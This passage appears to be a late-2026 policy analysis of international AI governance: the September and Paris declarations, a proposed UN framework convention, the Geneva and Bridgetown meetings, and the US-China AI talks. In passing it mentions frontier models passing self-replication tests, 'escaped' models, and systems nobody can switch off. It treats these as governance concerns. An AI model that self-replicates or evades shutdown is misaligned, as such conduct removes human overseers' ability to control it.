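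- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

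All three concern standards and the institutions to support them. The declaration is weaker than the call for binding government oversight that Garekar described. It uses the word "mandatory" only in its demand to companies, and the leaders did not promise to make the tests compulsory by law. A government could sign, explore an institution for several years, and then decide against creating one.

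At launch, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries a day later. Support extended beyond the West, and the signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

The United States and China did not sign the declaration, and Britain, France, Japan and India were not among its initial signatories. Most of the countries that signed at launch host no frontier developer, so their leaders were largely asking for rules on companies based elsewhere. The declaration is therefore fairly weak evidence that governments will accept costly standards at home, and better evidence of what countries that buy AI want from those that build it.

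### Nine governments and nine companies in Paris

A smaller group went into more detail on 9 November. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

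The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format so that people can compare them, and they will create a public collection of testing tools and results. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers.

In Paris, developers agreed to have mechanisms for shutting down any model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". The Global Call's examples of red lines include a ban on systems that nobody can immediately switch off. The Paris commitment addresses the same problem by giving developers a duty to build shutdown mechanisms. A developer that kept this commitment would largely comply with the ban, but it could not shut down copies of an open model that other people had downloaded.

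Other commitments are weaker. Developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models, but qualified the promise with both "where appropriate" and "as appropriate". The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text contains no deadlines or penalties.

CeSIA, one of the groups behind the Global Call, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That is true, but companies that would bear the costs signed it, and they had not signed September's declaration. A government that later wanted to make the shutdown commitment law could point out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted it.

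### Singapore's framework convention

On 26 September Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that states should explore all options for governing AI, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had also called for a common international legal framework.

A framework convention lets states agree on general principles first and on specific duties later. It usually works like this:

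1. States join a treaty that contains principles, a regular conference and perhaps a duty to share information, but few firm limits.
2. The conference studies the problem and negotiates protocols, which are separate treaties with specific duties.
3. Each state decides whether to ratify each protocol. A protocol binds only the states that do.
4. Under some protocols, members can later vote to tighten the limits without negotiating another treaty.

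The ozone treaties are the best example of a weak agreement becoming a strict one. In 1985 states agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, without limiting any chemical. Thirty months later, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by about the end of the century. Members then tightened this to an almost complete ban for rich countries from 1996. If they cannot reach consensus on a faster timetable, two-thirds of them can impose one on every member. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join.

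The climate treaties are a less encouraging example. States adopted a framework convention in 1992, but the first protocol with binding targets did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified that protocol.

For AI, the first protocol could require states to report serious incidents, and a later one could ban a capability once states had agreed how to measure it. This would let supporters of bans and supporters of standards begin together. But governments might sign the framework and never complete a protocol.

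Even the ozone timetable might be too slow, because in a similar period the best AI models went from rarely to usually succeeding at the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests.

Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before deployment, which is a baseline, and for clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, which could become red lines. He thought it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He also suggested an institution to set technical standards, perhaps like the International Telecommunication Union or the International Atomic Energy Agency. His proposal would leave the hardest decisions for later, as the 1985 ozone treaty did.

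### Geneva, Bridgetown and the demand for access

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. The more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). The co-chairs issued a summary of the discussions and of areas of "emerging" agreement, but the summary does not bind any government.

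Its recurring themes include human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation, but much of it concerns the gap between rich and poor countries. Speakers wanted more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, so that developing countries could shape AI as well as use it. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

A Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, hosted by Barbados on 23 November, had a similar outcome. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reported. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

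Many governments evidently consider access to AI at least as urgent as its dangers. They may therefore want something in return for supporting rules that mostly address the fears of richer countries. Members of the ozone treaty made such a bargain in 1990, when they created a fund to help poorer countries replace the restricted chemicals. An AI agreement could offer computing power and trained evaluators to countries that adopt its standards.

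In Bridgetown, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities have the greatest responsibility, and that only people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Xinhua). His November requests included both standards for frontier AI and bans for the military. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the framework will depend on his successor.

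### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

U.S. and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue around the time of Xi's September visit to Washington, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according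 to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The incident channel, which lets each government warn the other about an escaped model, is the closest the two countries have come to a shared baseline. Requiring such warnings would be a larger step.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping apparently agreed on a red line in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they wanted people always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

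It is hard to tell how far beyond, because Bessent described the agreement differently within the same interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said no major military operation should start without a human involved. A general might order an attack in which hundreds of drones then choose their own targets. The first version would forbid this if each choice of target counts as a military decision, but the second would allow it because a person started the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

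The United States objects to some international commitments on AI, but it will also sign agreements with larger groups when doing so protects its technology. In November it joined nine other countries, including Britain, Japan, India and Singapore, in a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

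### The Global Call's deadline

The Global Call urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, they have not done so. The Shenzhen understanding is a red line of sorts, but it has no published definition or enforcement mechanism, and it covers only two countries' armed forces.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They seem likely to spend much of that meeting on tariffs, since they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. An enforceable agreement on AI seems very unlikely.

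In 2025 Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but states have given themselves until 2028 to draft an instrument that may not be binding.

Soon after the launch, Segerie wrote that the campaign had produced about 300 media mentions, which he thought "already pretty good" even if governments never adopted the policy. He may be right that publicity helped put AI on diplomats' agenda, though the Hugging Face attack must have helped too. But when groups of governments responded in the autumn of 2026, they mostly asked for tests, incident reports and common standards. These are baselines, and the campaign has so far not won the red lines it sought.

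### Are bans easier because they are few?

Supporters of red lines expect rivals to agree on a short list of disasters to prevent more easily than on a long rulebook. The best evidence comes from the United States and China. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi apparently extended the principle in 2026. Each rule fits into one sentence, and the Trump administration agreed to the second even though it rejects global regulation of AI.

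But brevity cannot be the main reason. A ban on autonomous weapons also fits into one sentence, but states have discussed the subject for more than ten years without agreeing on a treaty. A ban on self-replicating AI is just as short, yet neither the September nor the Paris declaration contains one.

Under the bans that Washington and Beijing accepted, neither government has to admit inspectors, and neither seems to have given up a plan it valued. To verify the one-sentence Shenzhen understanding, the two governments would have to add long rules defining a major military action and what counts as human involvement, and give each other some evidence from classified systems.

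### Are standards easier because they forbid nothing?

The September and Paris declarations seem to support this second claim, because dozens of leaders and companies signed up to standards within a few weeks without having to accept an explicit ban. But the claim is partly wrong about what standards do. A rule that requires tests before release forbids releasing an untested model, and a developer that promises to be able to shut down its models has also promised not to run one it cannot stop.

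Governments seem to agree readily to standards mainly when the wording is loose or the burden falls on someone else. The more detailed Paris declaration also had less support, with nine countries behind it compared with 21 behind September's. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, since France may have invited fewer leaders.

The American position is stronger evidence, because the White House accepts standards in its own voluntary accord but rejects new global structures. The United States might therefore reject even a rule that prohibited nothing if an international body wrote it.

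Which rules states accept first depends on who is negotiating. Countries that mostly buy AI from abroad have started with standards for the companies that make it, while the United States and China, which host most of those companies, have started with a channel for communicating about AI incidents and limits on their own militaries' use of AI. Neither group's commitments are binding yet.
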